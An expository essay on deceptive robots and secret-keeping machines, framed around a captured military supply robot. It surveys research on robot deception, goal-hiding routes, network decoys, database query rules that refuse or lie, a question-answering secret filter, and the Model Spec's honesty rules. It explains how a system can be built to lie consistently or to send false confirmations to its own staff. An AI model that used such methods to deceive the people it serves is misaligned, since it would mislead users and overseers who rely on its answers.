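Before it looks for a trail, the program checks whether deception is worthwhile at all. It calculates two numbers from the outcome matrix, which Wagner and Arkin take from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. Interdependence (α) measures how far each side's results depend on what the other does. Correspondence (β) measures how far their interests agree. It is 1 when they gain together and −1 when one side's gain is the other's loss. In Wagner and Arkin's trial of the test, the program judged that a situation warranted deception only if

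α > 0.66 and β < −0.33

A robot has reason to deceive a soldier only if the soldier's choice affects the robot and the two want different outcomes. If they wanted the same outcome, true information would serve them both. To deceive him, the robot also needs a signal that it can produce and he can detect.

Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 outcome matrices with random payoffs, and 191 of them passed the test for when to deceive. A simulated robot that deceived in those cases and behaved honestly in the rest scored significantly more on average than one that never deceived, even when one deception in five failed. However, the simulation gave the opponent the false matrix directly, so it measured how much a successful deception is worth but not how hard it is to achieve. It also had no later rounds in which an opponent who had caught the robot lying could stop believing it.

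The test uses only payoffs, so it is a poor guide to whom a robot may deceive. Wagner and Arkin also ran it on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate. In their version, each side scores 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 12. Interdependence is 0.8 and correspondence is −0.8, so the test allows deception.

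Allies can easily be in this position. Two friendly units might both need a mined road cleared, with each able to send its robot or keep it safe, and each preferring that the other's robot take the risk. The test would allow one unit's robot to report that it was on its way while it stayed in its shed. Wagner and Arkin write that teammates rarely deceive each other because they share goals, but these two units share only some of theirs.

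A designer could exclude this dilemma by requiring almost total conflict before the robot may deceive, but no threshold can distinguish an ally from an enemy when their payoffs are identical. Wagner and Arkin's thresholds also exclude a purely competitive game that they list as warranting deception, because its interdependence is only 0.5. They say that the right thresholds depend on the application. For a military robot, checking who the other party is before calculating any payoffs would be the more important safeguard.

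### Hide-and-seek, simulated and real

Wagner and Arkin tested the choice of trail in simulation, with one robot hiding in one of three corridors and another searching a single corridor. There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of camera, microphone and infrared sensor, including none. Before hiding, the hider asked up to three yes-or-no questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider escaped in 78% of runs when it asked no questions and in 95% when it asked all three.

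Much of this success is due to luck. A seeker that picks a corridor at random misses the hider two times in three, and the seekers without sensors did miss it about 66% of the time. Deception without any knowledge of the seeker added some 11 percentage points to chance, and deception with full knowledge added about 28, which is close to the maximum. If the eight types of seeker appear equally often, one seeker in eight has no sensors, so it cannot notice a false trail and finds the hider by luck a third of the time. Even flawless deception of all the others would succeed in only about 96% of runs, about 29 points above chance.

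The seekers had no reason to doubt what they sensed, and they met each hider only once. Wagner and Arkin warn that a high success rate may only mean the opponent was weak, so they did not compare their algorithm with a rival one. The experiment is evidence, as they claim, that knowledge of the target helps a deceiver.

They then repeated the game with two small wheeled robots in a laboratory. Coloured markers stood along the way to the hiding places, and a robot driving past usually knocked some of them over. Each robot first made ten trips to every hiding place to learn which fallen markers indicated which hiding place. To deceive, the hider drove as if heading for the central hiding place, knocked over the red marker, and changed course after passing the markers.

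The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials, and all five failures came from clumsy driving. In two of them it tried to knock over the red marker and missed, and in the other three it accidentally hit a marker that showed where it was really going. It produced the wrong signal in seven trials altogether but still escaped in two of them.

The hider escaped in 15 of the 20 trials, only slightly more than the 13 or so expected if the seeker had guessed at random. The 13 trials in which the hider produced the signal it intended are better evidence. It escaped in all of them, which would happen by luck only about once in 200 attempts. The method works on a trusting opponent if the robot can carry it out. But a robot that tries to lay a false trail and fails may reveal where it went, and might have been safer leaving no trail.

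### The squirrel patrol and the bluffing bird

Arkin's group also copied a deception used by tree squirrels, which store nuts in several places and patrol them. When a rival is nearby, the squirrels visit empty stores instead. IEEE Spectrum reports that Arkin and his student Jaeeun Shim programmed a small robot to guard virtual food in the same way. A thief robot took 7.69 minutes on average to find the food when the guard patrolled the real stores, and 10.4 minutes when it switched to empty ones. Arkin suggests that robots guarding ammunition could use the method to hold out until reinforcements arrive.

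The deception delayed the thief by about 35%, but it did not stop the theft. It also relied on the thief's ignorance, because the thief knew only that guards visit stores. An opponent who had seen the switch before could exploit it by searching the places the guard stopped visiting when the opponent appeared.

*Robots that Need to Mislead*, Arkin's overview of the group's work, also describes a bluff. Some birds mob a predator to drive it off, and a weak bird that joins in is pretending to be stronger than it is. In simulations, bluffing worked best when the weak birds brought the mob up to the smallest size that would make the predator leave, because then it attacked none of them. When the mob was smaller than that, the predator attacked anyway, and complete honesty led to the fewest deaths. Arkin adds that deceiving an opponent for longer would take a far more sophisticated model of the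 opponent than any of these robots had.

### Hiding a destination

A robot that leaves no false trail can still reveal its destination by the way it moves. Suppose the supply robot leaves its depot and moves across a grid, one square at a time, north, south, east or west. The battalion is in a wood three squares west and six north of the depot. An empty wood lies three squares east and six north. Both woods are nine moves from the depot. An enemy drone watches from above.

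Liu and colleagues describe a common way to infer a destination from a route. For each possible destination, the observer works out how much further the robot will have travelled than necessary if it is going there. A destination that would make the route so far look wasteful is less likely. Write w and e for the wasted squares if the robot is heading for the western or the eastern wood. If the observer starts with no preference, then

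P(west) = exp(−w) / (exp(−w) + exp(−e))

If the robot first moves one square west, it adds no distance to its trip to the battalion. But it is now ten squares from the eastern wood, so a trip there would take eleven squares in total instead of nine. With w = 0 and e = 2, the formula gives the western wood a probability of 88%. A planner can run the same calculation for every route in advance and choose one that keeps the observer uncertain or misleads him.

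| Route to the battalion | Squares travelled | Probability the observer gives to the empty wood |
|---|---|---|
| Three west, then six north | 9 | 12% after the first square, then lower |
| Six north, then three west | 9 | 50% for the first six squares |
| Six north, one east, then four west | 11 | 88% after the seventh square |
| Six north, two east, then five west | 13 | 98% after the eighth square |

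On this grid, the robot can hide its destination for two-thirds of the journey without travelling any farther, by taking the shortest route that suits both woods. To make the observer believe it is heading for the wrong wood, it must travel 22% farther for a feint of one square and 44% farther for a feint of two. The straight run north withholds information, while the feint to the east tries to create a false belief.

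Neither trick works to the end of the path. Whichever one the robot used, its final three moves take it nearer to the battalion's wood than to the empty one, and the observer's estimate shifts to the true destination. Peta Masters and Sebastian Sardina, whose work Liu and colleagues build on, found that every path has a last deceptive point. Within a certain distance of the goal, the robot gains nothing from further tricks and should go straight there.

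A false belief planted beforehand can wear off just as quickly. Suppose a fake radio message has left the observer 90% sure that the robot is going to the empty wood. By the same formula, one move west reduces that to 55%, and a second to 14%. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a pursuer who knows that deception is possible and revises his beliefs in this way. Their evader picks one of several beaches to land on, and the pursuer knows which beaches are possible but not which one was picked. They found that such learning largely cancels the effect of an initial false belief. When the pursuer practised deception too, a slow pursuer could gain by posing as agile, but an agile one gained nothing by posing as slow.

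### Clear to friends, obscure to enemies

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a robot can hide its goal from an observer with limited sensors, such as one who learns only roughly which way the robot is moving. The planner looks for a plan whose visible traces fit at least k possible goals, one real and the rest decoys. This can keep the real goal hidden even after the robot has reached it. The planner needs an accurate model of what the observer can detect, because an observer with finer sensors than the model assumes may be able to identify the real goal.

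An enemy who obtains the planning software can also enter each possible goal as if it were the real one and see which of them produces the traces he observed. Sreedharan and colleagues counter this with a planner that randomly draws a set of k goals, including the real one, and then randomly picks one of the set to stand in for it. The planner makes a plan for the stand-in, and the robot follows a plan to its real goal that looks the same to an observer. If the goals are independent of one another, even an enemy with unlimited computing power can identify the real one with a probability of at most 1/k, or 25% with four goals. This protection matters for military robots because a captured robot may have the planner on board.

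Hiding from an enemy can also confuse one's own side. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of an automated truck that has to deliver two packages. Factories A and B each hold two, so there are six possible pairs. An enemy observer sees packages being loaded but can't tell them apart. A friendly observer can see from barcode records which factory each package came from.

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has to consider four possible pairs. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which packages are on board, while the enemy still has to consider all six pairs. Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the number of goals the friend considers possible from the number the enemy considers possible, then dividing by the largest possible difference. Taking both packages from one factory scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, and taking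 one from each scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

The truck deceives nobody and sends no message. The friend understands more than the enemy because he has the barcode records, and he loses that advantage as soon as the enemy gets into them. Often a robot has to be less clear to its friends to stay obscure to its enemies. The method also assumes that every observer is a friend or an enemy. A farmer who watches the road to decide whether to leave home is neither, and he has no access to the barcodes, so whatever confuses the enemy will confuse him too.

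### Learning to hide a goal

These planners need a model of how the world responds to each action. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which can learn without such a model. They trained an agent separately for the real goal and for each of several bogus ones, which produced estimates of how much future reward each action would bring under each goal.

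One of their agents uses these estimates to choose the action that leaves an observer most uncertain, from among those that still bring it closer to the real goal. It drops a bogus goal from the calculation once its route has made that goal implausible, because otherwise it would zigzag between all the goals. Another agent mixes sensible moves with moves that make no sense for any goal, in a proportion the designer sets.

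Liu and colleagues tested the agents on maps with up to five possible destinations and in the video game *Pac-Man*. At each step of a route, they took the probability the observer gave to the likeliest wrong goal and subtracted the probability it gave to the right one. The route's score was the average of these differences. An honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguous one −0.16. The irrational agent scored −0.13 in its milder setting and −0.009 in its stronger one. All the deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, but every score was below zero, so on average the observer still rated the right goal as more likely than the wrong ones. Only the irrational agent's stronger setting made the observer rate the right goal and the likeliest wrong one almost equally, and its routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest ones. A supply robot that took such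 a route would burn more fuel and spend more time where the enemy could see it.

The observer in those tests was an algorithm that did not account for deception. Liu and colleagues also showed the routes to 69 people and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random even for the honest agent. The deceptive agents still misled them after three-quarters, although with only three destinations, the ambiguous agent's destination was no harder to guess at that point than the honest agent's. The warning also tended to make people misjudge honest agents early on, presumably because they expected a trick. The participants earned four dollars each and had little reason to concentrate, so trained observers with lives at stake might do better.

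### Decoys on computer networks

Deception by machines is already routine on computer networks. Defenders set up decoy computers called honeypots, and some systems automatically determine when to use one. Landsborough and colleagues describe a system called Chaos, which gives computers random network addresses, inserts fake replies and diverts traffic to a decoy server. It does this more readily for machines it rates as at risk.

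Attackers have learned to spot decoys. One decoy, GasPot, imitates the gauge on a fuel tank. Researchers found 17 copies of it on the internet by looking for devices that kept the default settings, understood only some of the commands that a real gauge accepts, or sent back suspiciously regular readings. A commercial detection tool found nine. GasPot also answered faster than real gauges. As with green paint and infrared, a decoy has to be convincing in every respect that the opponent can measure.

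Defenders can exploit attackers' wariness of honeypots by making real computers look like honeypots, so that careful attackers leave them alone. Landsborough and colleagues proposed building such disguises, but their paper reports no results for them.

Decoys, which defenders use against intruders, can also catch people on the defender's own side. In one experiment that Landsborough and colleagues describe, students played bankers who could earn extra commission by improperly passing loan applicants to an outside lender. The researchers added fake applications to the bankers' list. When fakes made up 20% of the list, the researchers detected all the diverted loans.

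### What happened when attackers knew about the decoys

The most thorough test of network decoys is the Tularosa study, which was designed to separate the effect of decoys from the effect of being told about them (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, *The Tularosa Study*). In it, 138 professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their networks and find the weak points, spent a full day attacking a test network (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*).

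The researchers compared four groups of testers. The first faced a network with decoys but was not told about them. The second was told there might be deception on the network, although it had no decoys. The third got both the decoys and the warning, and a control group got neither.

Decoys attracted the most attention when nobody had mentioned them. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's thesis, which reported that unwarned testers on a network with decoys set off significantly more decoy alerts by scanning, probing or touching the fake machines. The paper also presents a computer model in which 99.99% of trusting, unsuspicious attackers engaged with the decoys. This result agrees with the experiment but adds little independent support, because the modellers had set the simulated attackers' belief high and their scepticism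 low.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues found that decoys combined with the warning about deception had the greatest impact on the attackers compared with the control group. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) reports that both the decoys and the warning affected the testers' ability to make progress towards real targets. Testers who believed deception was present were also more likely to report confusion, self-doubt and frustration.

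A trial in several phases, described in a paper published by USENIX, an association for computer systems research, suggests how this happens. Experts who knew about the decoys behaved differently but were no better at identifying or avoiding them. They grew more cautious and avoided computers running Windows XP, concentrating on those with Windows 7, although each system was running on both real machines and decoys. As a result, they left alone some real, outdated computers that would have been easy targets.

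If a defender wants to study attackers or catch them early, silence about the decoys is better, because unwarned attackers touch more of them. If he mainly wants to keep attackers away from real machines, a warning helps, and it can be true. Some testers were falsely told that decoys were present, but the most effective condition combined real decoys with a true statement about them. An army could likewise announce that its robots may give false answers under questioning, which might lead a captor to doubt the true answers as well.

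The study tested only people, so it doesn't show that this would work on every opponent. Confusion, self-doubt and frustration are human reactions. An automated attacker that methodically tests one machine after another could waste time on the decoys but be unaffected by the warning.

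## Can a machine keep a secret by refusing to answer, or must it sometimes lie?

A machine can keep a secret without lying, but only if its decision to refuse does not depend on what the truth is. Computer scientists worked this out for databases in controlled query evaluation, the study of how a system can answer truthfully, refuse or lie without ever revealing a secret. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet analysed refusal in 1983. Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Foundations of secure deductive databases*, then developed a theory of databases that may lie to their users. Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti later compared the two methods and combined them.

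The captured supply robot has the same problem as these databases. Suppose the enemy officer has worked out from the terrain that the battalion must be in one of three woods, A, B or C. The battalion is in A, north of the river. The officer can ask as many yes-or-no questions as he likes, and he remembers the answers.

A robot that refused every question would keep the secret. But its software also has to tell friendly drivers about roads and fuel, and it can't always determine who is asking. Engineers therefore want a rule that lets it answer as much as is safe.

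### How a refusal gives the secret away

Suppose the robot must hide only that the battalion is at A. The officer asks whether it is at B, and the robot truthfully says no. He then asks whether it is at A, and the robot refuses to answer. If the battalion were at C, the robot would have nothing to hide and would say no. The refusal therefore reveals that the battalion is at A.

*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) calls this a meta-inference because the officer draws it from how the system chooses its answers, not from their content. This requires him to know which facts the robot protects and how it decides to refuse. A designer should assume that the officer knows both. Anyone can guess that a battalion's position is secret, and an enemy who has captured one robot can study its software before questioning the next.

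### Refusing whatever the truth is

The repair is to refuse whenever either possible answer would give the secret away, regardless of which answer is true. Write K for everything the officer knows, including the robot's earlier answers, and q for the statement he asks about. The robot refuses if

K ∧ q implies a secret, or K ∧ ¬q implies a secret

In every other case it tells the truth. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* describes this rule for databases that have a yes or no answer to every question.

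At the start, K contains the fact that the battalion is in exactly one of the three woods. If the officer asks about A, answering "yes" would reveal the secret, so the robot refuses to answer, as it would if the battalion were somewhere else. If he asks about B, neither answer singles out A, so the robot says no. If he then asks about C, answering "no" would leave only A, so the robot refuses again. The officer now knows that the battalion is at A or C. He can't narrow it down further, because he would have heard the same three replies if it were at C.

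The rule guarantees that for every secret, there is a possible situation in which the secret is false and the system would have given the same answers to the same questions. To prove a version of this for databases with gaps in their records, Biskup and Weibert construct a second database that contains only what the user knew at the start and the facts he got from the first database. The second database doesn't contain the secret, because the rule never lets these facts imply a secret, and it would have given the same answers.

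A robot that keeps a secret by refusing to answer sometimes refuses even when the true answer would do no harm. If the battalion really were at C, the robot would still have to refuse the question about A. But every answer it does give is true. Biskup and Weibert consider this important in military systems, and in hospitals, where doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medicine.

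The officer can still make a good guess, because the guarantee only keeps him from being certain. He began with three woods and ended with two, and if he has enough shells he can fire at both. He may also know more than the designers assumed. If a drone has already shown him that C is empty, the robot's honest "no" about B reveals the battalion. The designers can prevent both problems by listing all three locations as secrets. The robot then refuses all three questions, and the officer learns nothing from its refusals.

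How often a system refuses to answer also matters, because a rare refusal is suspicious. The *Glomarization FAQ*, an online essay about refusing questions on principle, considers someone who robs banks on 1% of days and refuses to say what he did on those days and some others. If he refuses on 2% of days in total, then by Bayes' rule a refusal raises the chance that he robbed a bank that day from 1% to 50%. If he refuses on 10% of days, it raises the chance to 10%. The chance stays at 1% only if he refuses every day. A robot that refuses to discuss its route only on some nights has the same problem, even if it has nothing to hide on some of them.

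### Lying consistently

A lying system never refuses. It answers truthfully until the truth would do harm, and then it gives the opposite answer. Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, state the rule exactly. For secrets s₁ to sₙ, the system lies if

K ∧ (the true answer) implies s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ … ∨ sₙ

K now contains what the officer would know if he believed everything the system had told him, including the false answers. The system has to protect each secret and also the statement "at least one of these secrets is true."

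If only A is secret, the robot falsely says no when the officer asks about A, then truthfully says no about B. The true answer about C is also no, but the officer already believes the battalion is at one of the three locations, so a third no would contradict that belief. To keep protecting A, the robot has to say yes to C, which gives him a false location.

The order of the officer's questions determines which false location the robot names. If he had asked about C before B, the robot would have truthfully ruled out C and then falsely placed the battalion at B. No planner chose the location or checked who lives nearby. If C is next to a farm, naming C could get the farm shelled. A planner could avoid this by writing the false answers in advance, as a cover story.

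The lying rule gives the same guarantee as the refusing rule. If the battalion were at C, the robot would truthfully answer no, no and yes, the same answers it gives when the battalion is at A. An officer who has studied the software can conclude from a "yes" about C only that the battalion is at A or C, which is all he would have learned from the refusing robot. Lying works better than refusing only if the officer doesn't know the rule and believes the answer.

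A lie can also reveal more than a refusal. If the officer's drone has shown him that C is empty, he knows that the robot lied, and if he understands the rule, he also knows that the battalion is at A. A robot that treats all three locations as secret and refuses every question would still keep the secret, because its refusals add nothing to what the officer learned from the drone.

### When all three locations are secret

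Lying can fail when the designer lists all three locations as secrets and the officer knows that one of them is right. Suppose the robot protects each location separately and says no when the officer asks about A. If he then asks about B, he will conclude from a "yes" that the battalion is at B and from a "no" that it is at C, and both are on the list. Biskup and Weibert call this a hopeless situation, in which every available answer is harmful.

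The lying rule avoids such dead ends by protecting "A or B or C", so that K never comes to imply it. But the officer knew "A or B or C" before he asked anything, so the rule's starting condition fails. If an engineer ran the program anyway, every true answer would fail the test and the robot would lie every time, saying no about A and yes about both B and C. The officer would notice that the battalion cannot be in two woods, and he could find it by reversing all the answers. The refusing robot avoids this problem by refusing all three questions.

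This failure doesn't show that every lie must fail, because the rule counts naming any listed location as a disclosure, even if it is the wrong one. A planner who drops that requirement can give the robot one fixed story, such as "the battalion is at C". If he picks the wood without regard to where the battalion is, the story reveals nothing, but it will be true about one time in three. If he picks at random between the two wrong woods, the story is always false, but an officer who knows this can rule out C. If there were only two woods, the officer would then know where the battalion was.

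A system that can both lie and refuse tells the truth if the truth is harmless, lies if only the true answer is harmful, and refuses if both the true and the false answer are harmful. Because it can refuse then, it no longer has to hide the fact that at least one of the secrets is true.

The table shows what each kind of robot replies when the battalion is at A and the officer asks about A, B and C in that order. It also shows which woods an officer who knows the rule would still consider possible.

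| Rule | Replies if only A is secret | Woods still possible | Replies if all three are secret | Woods still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | refusal, no, refusal | A or C | refusal, refusal, refusal | A, B or C |
| Lying | no, no, yes | A or C | the rule cannot start | – |
| Mixed | no, no, yes | A or C | no, refusal, refusal | A, B or C |

The mixed robot does well when everything is secret. It would deny that the battalion was at A regardless of the battalion's location, so an informed officer learns nothing, while an uninformed one wrongly rules out A. But anyone who relies on its answers must remember that some are false, and a friendly driver can't tell which.

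Some questions are sensitive whichever answer is true. For example, the enemy gains from learning that the battalion will move tonight, and also from learning that it won't. The lying rule fails here for the same reason as with the three woods, because everyone knows that the battalion either will or won't move. The refusing and mixed systems both refuse to answer. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares twelve such cases, which differ in the kind of secret, whether the user knows what is secret, and whether the system refuses, lies or does both.

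### When the robot may not know the answer

Robots often have gaps in their records, so they have a third possible reply, "I don't know". Biskup and Weibert show that a system can't always give this reply, even when it's true. Suppose the robot must hide a "yes" about A. If it refuses only when the answer is yes, a refusal reveals the answer. Biskup and Weibert therefore have the robot refuse when it has no record as well. A refusal could then mean either "yes" or that the robot has no record, and the robot can still truthfully say no when it knows that the battalion is elsewhere.

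The robot must therefore sometimes refuse to answer even when it has nothing to hide. Biskup and Weibert prove that if users know what is secret and how the system works, no system that relies on refusal can keep its secrets with fewer of these extra refusals. The method also works only if the officer believes the robot might not have the information. If he watched it drive back from wood A an hour ago, he will take a refusal to mean yes.

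A robot that is allowed to lie can keep a secret by saying "I don't know" when it knows the answer is yes. This is a lie about the robot's own records, though people may hear it as a polite refusal. A commander who forbids robots to lie must also forbid this answer when they do know, and give them a reply such as "I can't discuss that" to use whether or not they have the information.

### Clearance levels and cover stories in databases

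Armed forces mostly protect stored secrets by a simpler method, which controls who can open a record but not what someone can work out from it. Each record has a classification, and each user has a clearance. In the standard model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for US military computers in the 1970s, users can't read records above their own level. Programs that handle secret data also can't write to a lower level, so they can't copy secrets to where less-cleared users could read them. Further labels can limit access to people who need to know the information.

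If these labels are right, the friendly soldier can't open the movement order. But administrators usually assign access rights when they set up the system, so they would have to foresee every harmful question or sequence of questions, as Biskup and Weibert point out.

Locking a record can also reveal information. Suppose a supply clerk without the clearance tries to enter a delivery for vehicle 7, and the database already holds a secret delivery for that vehicle that night. If the database rejects his entry as a duplicate, he learns that a secret delivery exists. As Biskup and colleagues explain, databases with several security levels therefore accept the new entry and keep both versions, which is called polyinstantiation. Officers with the clearance see ammunition going to A, and the clerk sees his own entry, perhaps rations going to C. An administrator can also deliberately use this mechanism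 to store a cover story at the lower level.

The people who read that cover story are on the army's own side. A clerk who believes it may send a second lorry to C to save the robot a journey.

Biskup and colleagues extend the lying method to users who change records as well as read them. Their solution shows how far such a system might mislead its own staff. For example, a rule might forbid two units from using the same wood. If the clerk tries to book A for a field kitchen and the system rejects the booking because of this rule, he can infer that another unit is there. Under their method, the system first checks whether admitting the clash would reveal a secret. If it would, the system reports that the booking succeeded but leaves the data unchanged.

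Even a report that a change succeeded can reveal something. If one of two bridges must always have a guard, and the system tells the clerk that it has "changed" the first bridge to guarded, he can infer that the first was unguarded and that the second therefore already had a guard.

The false confirmation protects the secret only until the kitchen crew drives into the battalion's wood. A system that refuses to answer could avoid the lie by sending every booking for these woods to a staff officer, whether or not the wood is free. The clerk would wait longer, but he could rely on the answer.

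### How harmless facts combine into a secret

A user can learn a secret by combining answers that don't reveal it individually. Biskup gives the example of a bank in which every account number is unique. A user asks for a client's account number and then for the balance of the account with that number. Together, the two replies reveal how much the client has in that account.

The supply robot could reveal the battalion's location in the same way. Suppose it left the depot at nine, returned at eleven, spent half an hour unloading and drove at 20 kilometres an hour. It was on the road for an hour and a half, so it covered 30 kilometres, 15 in each direction. If A is the only one of the three woods 15 kilometres from the depot by road, anyone who knows these facts can work out that the battalion is there. A clerk who classified the facts one at a time might mark them all as routine, since none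 of them refers to a wood.

Controlled query evaluation handles this by testing each new question against everything in K, including the system's earlier answers. The system would give the officer some of these facts and refuse once the next one could complete the calculation. To keep particular facts available to friendly drivers, a designer would have to plan which others to withhold.

But the system has to know what is in K, the set of facts the questioner already knows. If the officer has learned the robot's speed from a captured manual, the robot must refuse sooner. If two officers question two robots and compare notes, neither robot has a full record of what the officers have been told. Since a robot can't know everything its enemy knows, its designer has to assume that the enemy is well informed, and the more knowledge he assumes, the more often the robot refuses.

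The tests also take computing time. Bonatti and colleagues proved that answering securely with only yes and no is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and the time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A robot with three woods and a few rules can run the tests quickly, but one with thousands of records and a large body of assumed enemy knowledge might not.

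Researchers are still trying to make these systems more useful without weakening them. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, work with ontologies, formal descriptions of how the things in a database relate to one another. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an extension that has richer rules about what to protect and still aims to give users as many answers as it safely can.

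### "Neither confirm nor deny" in US law

US government agencies have a formal way of refusing to answer that is the same whatever the truth is. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must normally say what it is withholding. But even that can disclose a secret. If an intelligence agency admits it has a file on someone but won't release it, the requester learns that the agency was interested in that person.

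A refusal to confirm or deny is usually called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes had built the ship to mine the seabed. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the operation out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976 a federal appeals court required the CIA to justify this reply publicly in as much detail as it could, and courts have since accepted such replies where an agency can show that whether the records exist is itself secret.

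The reply protects a secret only if agencies also give it when they have no records. If an agency said "we have nothing" whenever that was true and declined to comment otherwise, its refusals would reveal that it had records. This is the same mistake made by the robot that refused to answer only when asked about A.

In 1986 Congress went further and allowed law enforcement agencies to treat a few narrow categories of records, such as some about informants and foreign intelligence, as though the Act did not apply to them. The Justice Department took this to mean that an agency could tell a requester it had no records responsive to the request. Defenders of this reply could say it was literally true, because excluded records fall outside the Act. But a requester would take it to mean that no such records exist, so it is at least a palter, a true statement that misleads.

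Muslim organisations in southern California sued the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for records of its surveillance of them. The government gave the court the same misleading account of what records existed as it had given the organisations, and later argued that national security required it. In 2011 Judge Cormac Carney ruled that the FBI could keep the records secret but that the government may not mislead a court. He also imposed sanctions, which an appeals court reversed on procedural grounds in 2013. The Justice Department meanwhile proposed a regulation telling agencies to respond as if excluded records did not exist, but withdrew it in late 2011 after members of Congress and civil liberties groups objected.

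Judge Carney's ruling treats whether to keep a secret and how to keep it as separate questions. The FBI could have shown the judge the records in private without telling the organisations anything. A robot's designers can likewise let the investigator who asks about the shelled farm see the robot's records in private, without disclosing them to others.

### A filter that tried to keep secrets

The database methods need facts in logical form, but people question a robot in ordinary language. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (Rollings, O'Sullivan and Kulshrestha, 2023) describes an early prototype for plain text. It used small language models, far weaker than today's, to find answers in a given passage.

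One model answered the user's question from the full collection of documents. A second model answered the same question from a separate file that contained only secrets. The program blocked the reply if the similarity score between the two answers exceeded 0.5. Rollings and colleagues tested this design and some alternatives in 325 experiments, with up to 32 secret passages.

| System | Accuracy | Leakage | Harmless answers wrongly blocked |
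|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Filter on the answers | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Secrets deleted from the documents | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

These figures are for the RoBERTa model, and the results for a smaller model were similar. Rollings and colleagues define leakage as the proportion of secret-containing answers that the filter missed. The unprotected system had no filter, so its leakage would be 1 by that definition, and the reported 0.43 is presumably a share of all answers. If so, the filter stopped about two leaks in five. Part of the fall in accuracy is intended, because a correct answer that the system withholds no longer counts as correct.

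Some secrets leaked because the two models found different answers. When asked which mountain has snow all year, the main model gave Mount Kenya, which came from a secret passage. The checking model found Mount Wilson in the secret file. Because the answers didn't match, Mount Kenya wasn't blocked.

The program made the opposite mistake with numbers. When someone asked how many weight rooms an athletic centre had, it blocked the harmless answer "three" because the checking model had found "two" in a secret passage about chemistry. This filter would work badly in a supply robot, since people would often ask it about times, distances and quantities.

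As Rollings and colleagues raised the share of questions about secrets, leakage rose steeply, and at the highest share nearly half of all secrets got out. Their interrogator picked questions at random from the secret topics, so a skilled one might extract more. They left to future work the problem of an interrogator who works out a secret by combining harmless answers.

The filter also has the flaw that the database researchers had fixed. It blocks answers that match a secret, so a user who sees that his question was blocked learns that he was close. Rollings and colleagues wanted to hide the blocking from users, partly because research on human deception suggests that an unnoticed omission works better than a lie, which people can check against other sources. But they left open what the system should say instead. An evasive answer might hide the omission, but "I don't know" would be a lie.

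Keeping the secrets in a separate file also creates a risk if an enemy captures the robot. The prototype stored this file as plain text, so anyone who opened the machine could read the secrets without having to search for them among its other data.

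## Do the honesty rules written for civilian AI cover military systems?

They mostly don't. European Union law exempts purely military AI systems, and the British and professional standards on transparent robots are voluntary. AI companies' own rules come closer to covering military systems, because armed forces now buy models from those companies, but they wrote the rules mainly for their public products. Much of what governs the classified versions is secret.

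Suppose the supply robot spoke through a large language model, a program trained on text to reply in ordinary language. The model might come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company publishes a document on how its models should behave, and both documents cover secrets.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI announced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It grouped the rules under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. The previous version dated from 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

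OpenAI (2025) set out that order in the version of 27 October 2025. Nobody can override the root rules. Below them come OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from the developer (the customer who builds a product on the model), then instructions from the user, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. For the supply robot, the army or its contractor would be the developer, and anyone who spoke into the microphone, including the enemy officer, would probably count as a user. A speaker's rank depends on the channel his message arrives through, so the developer would have to tell the model which speakers are friendly and what each is allowed to know.

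In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model to keep privileged information, such as a developer's confidential instructions, from users who try to extract it. The model should refuse without confirming or denying what the instructions contain. It may also decline to discuss whether they exist, but it should not lie about them, for example by denying that they exist.

Honesty is a user-level rule in that version, and developers can explicitly override user-level rules. An army that gave the robot the cover story "the battalion is south of the river" could therefore argue that it had overridden the rule for that answer, but it could not argue this if the robot made up the story without being told to.

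Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two examples from the October 2026 version. In the first, a user who has told ChatGPT in confidence that she is pregnant later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention only dietary restrictions. This is true and keeps her secret, although a colleague may wrongly guess that she has an allergy. In the second, a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family and must admit that it failed.

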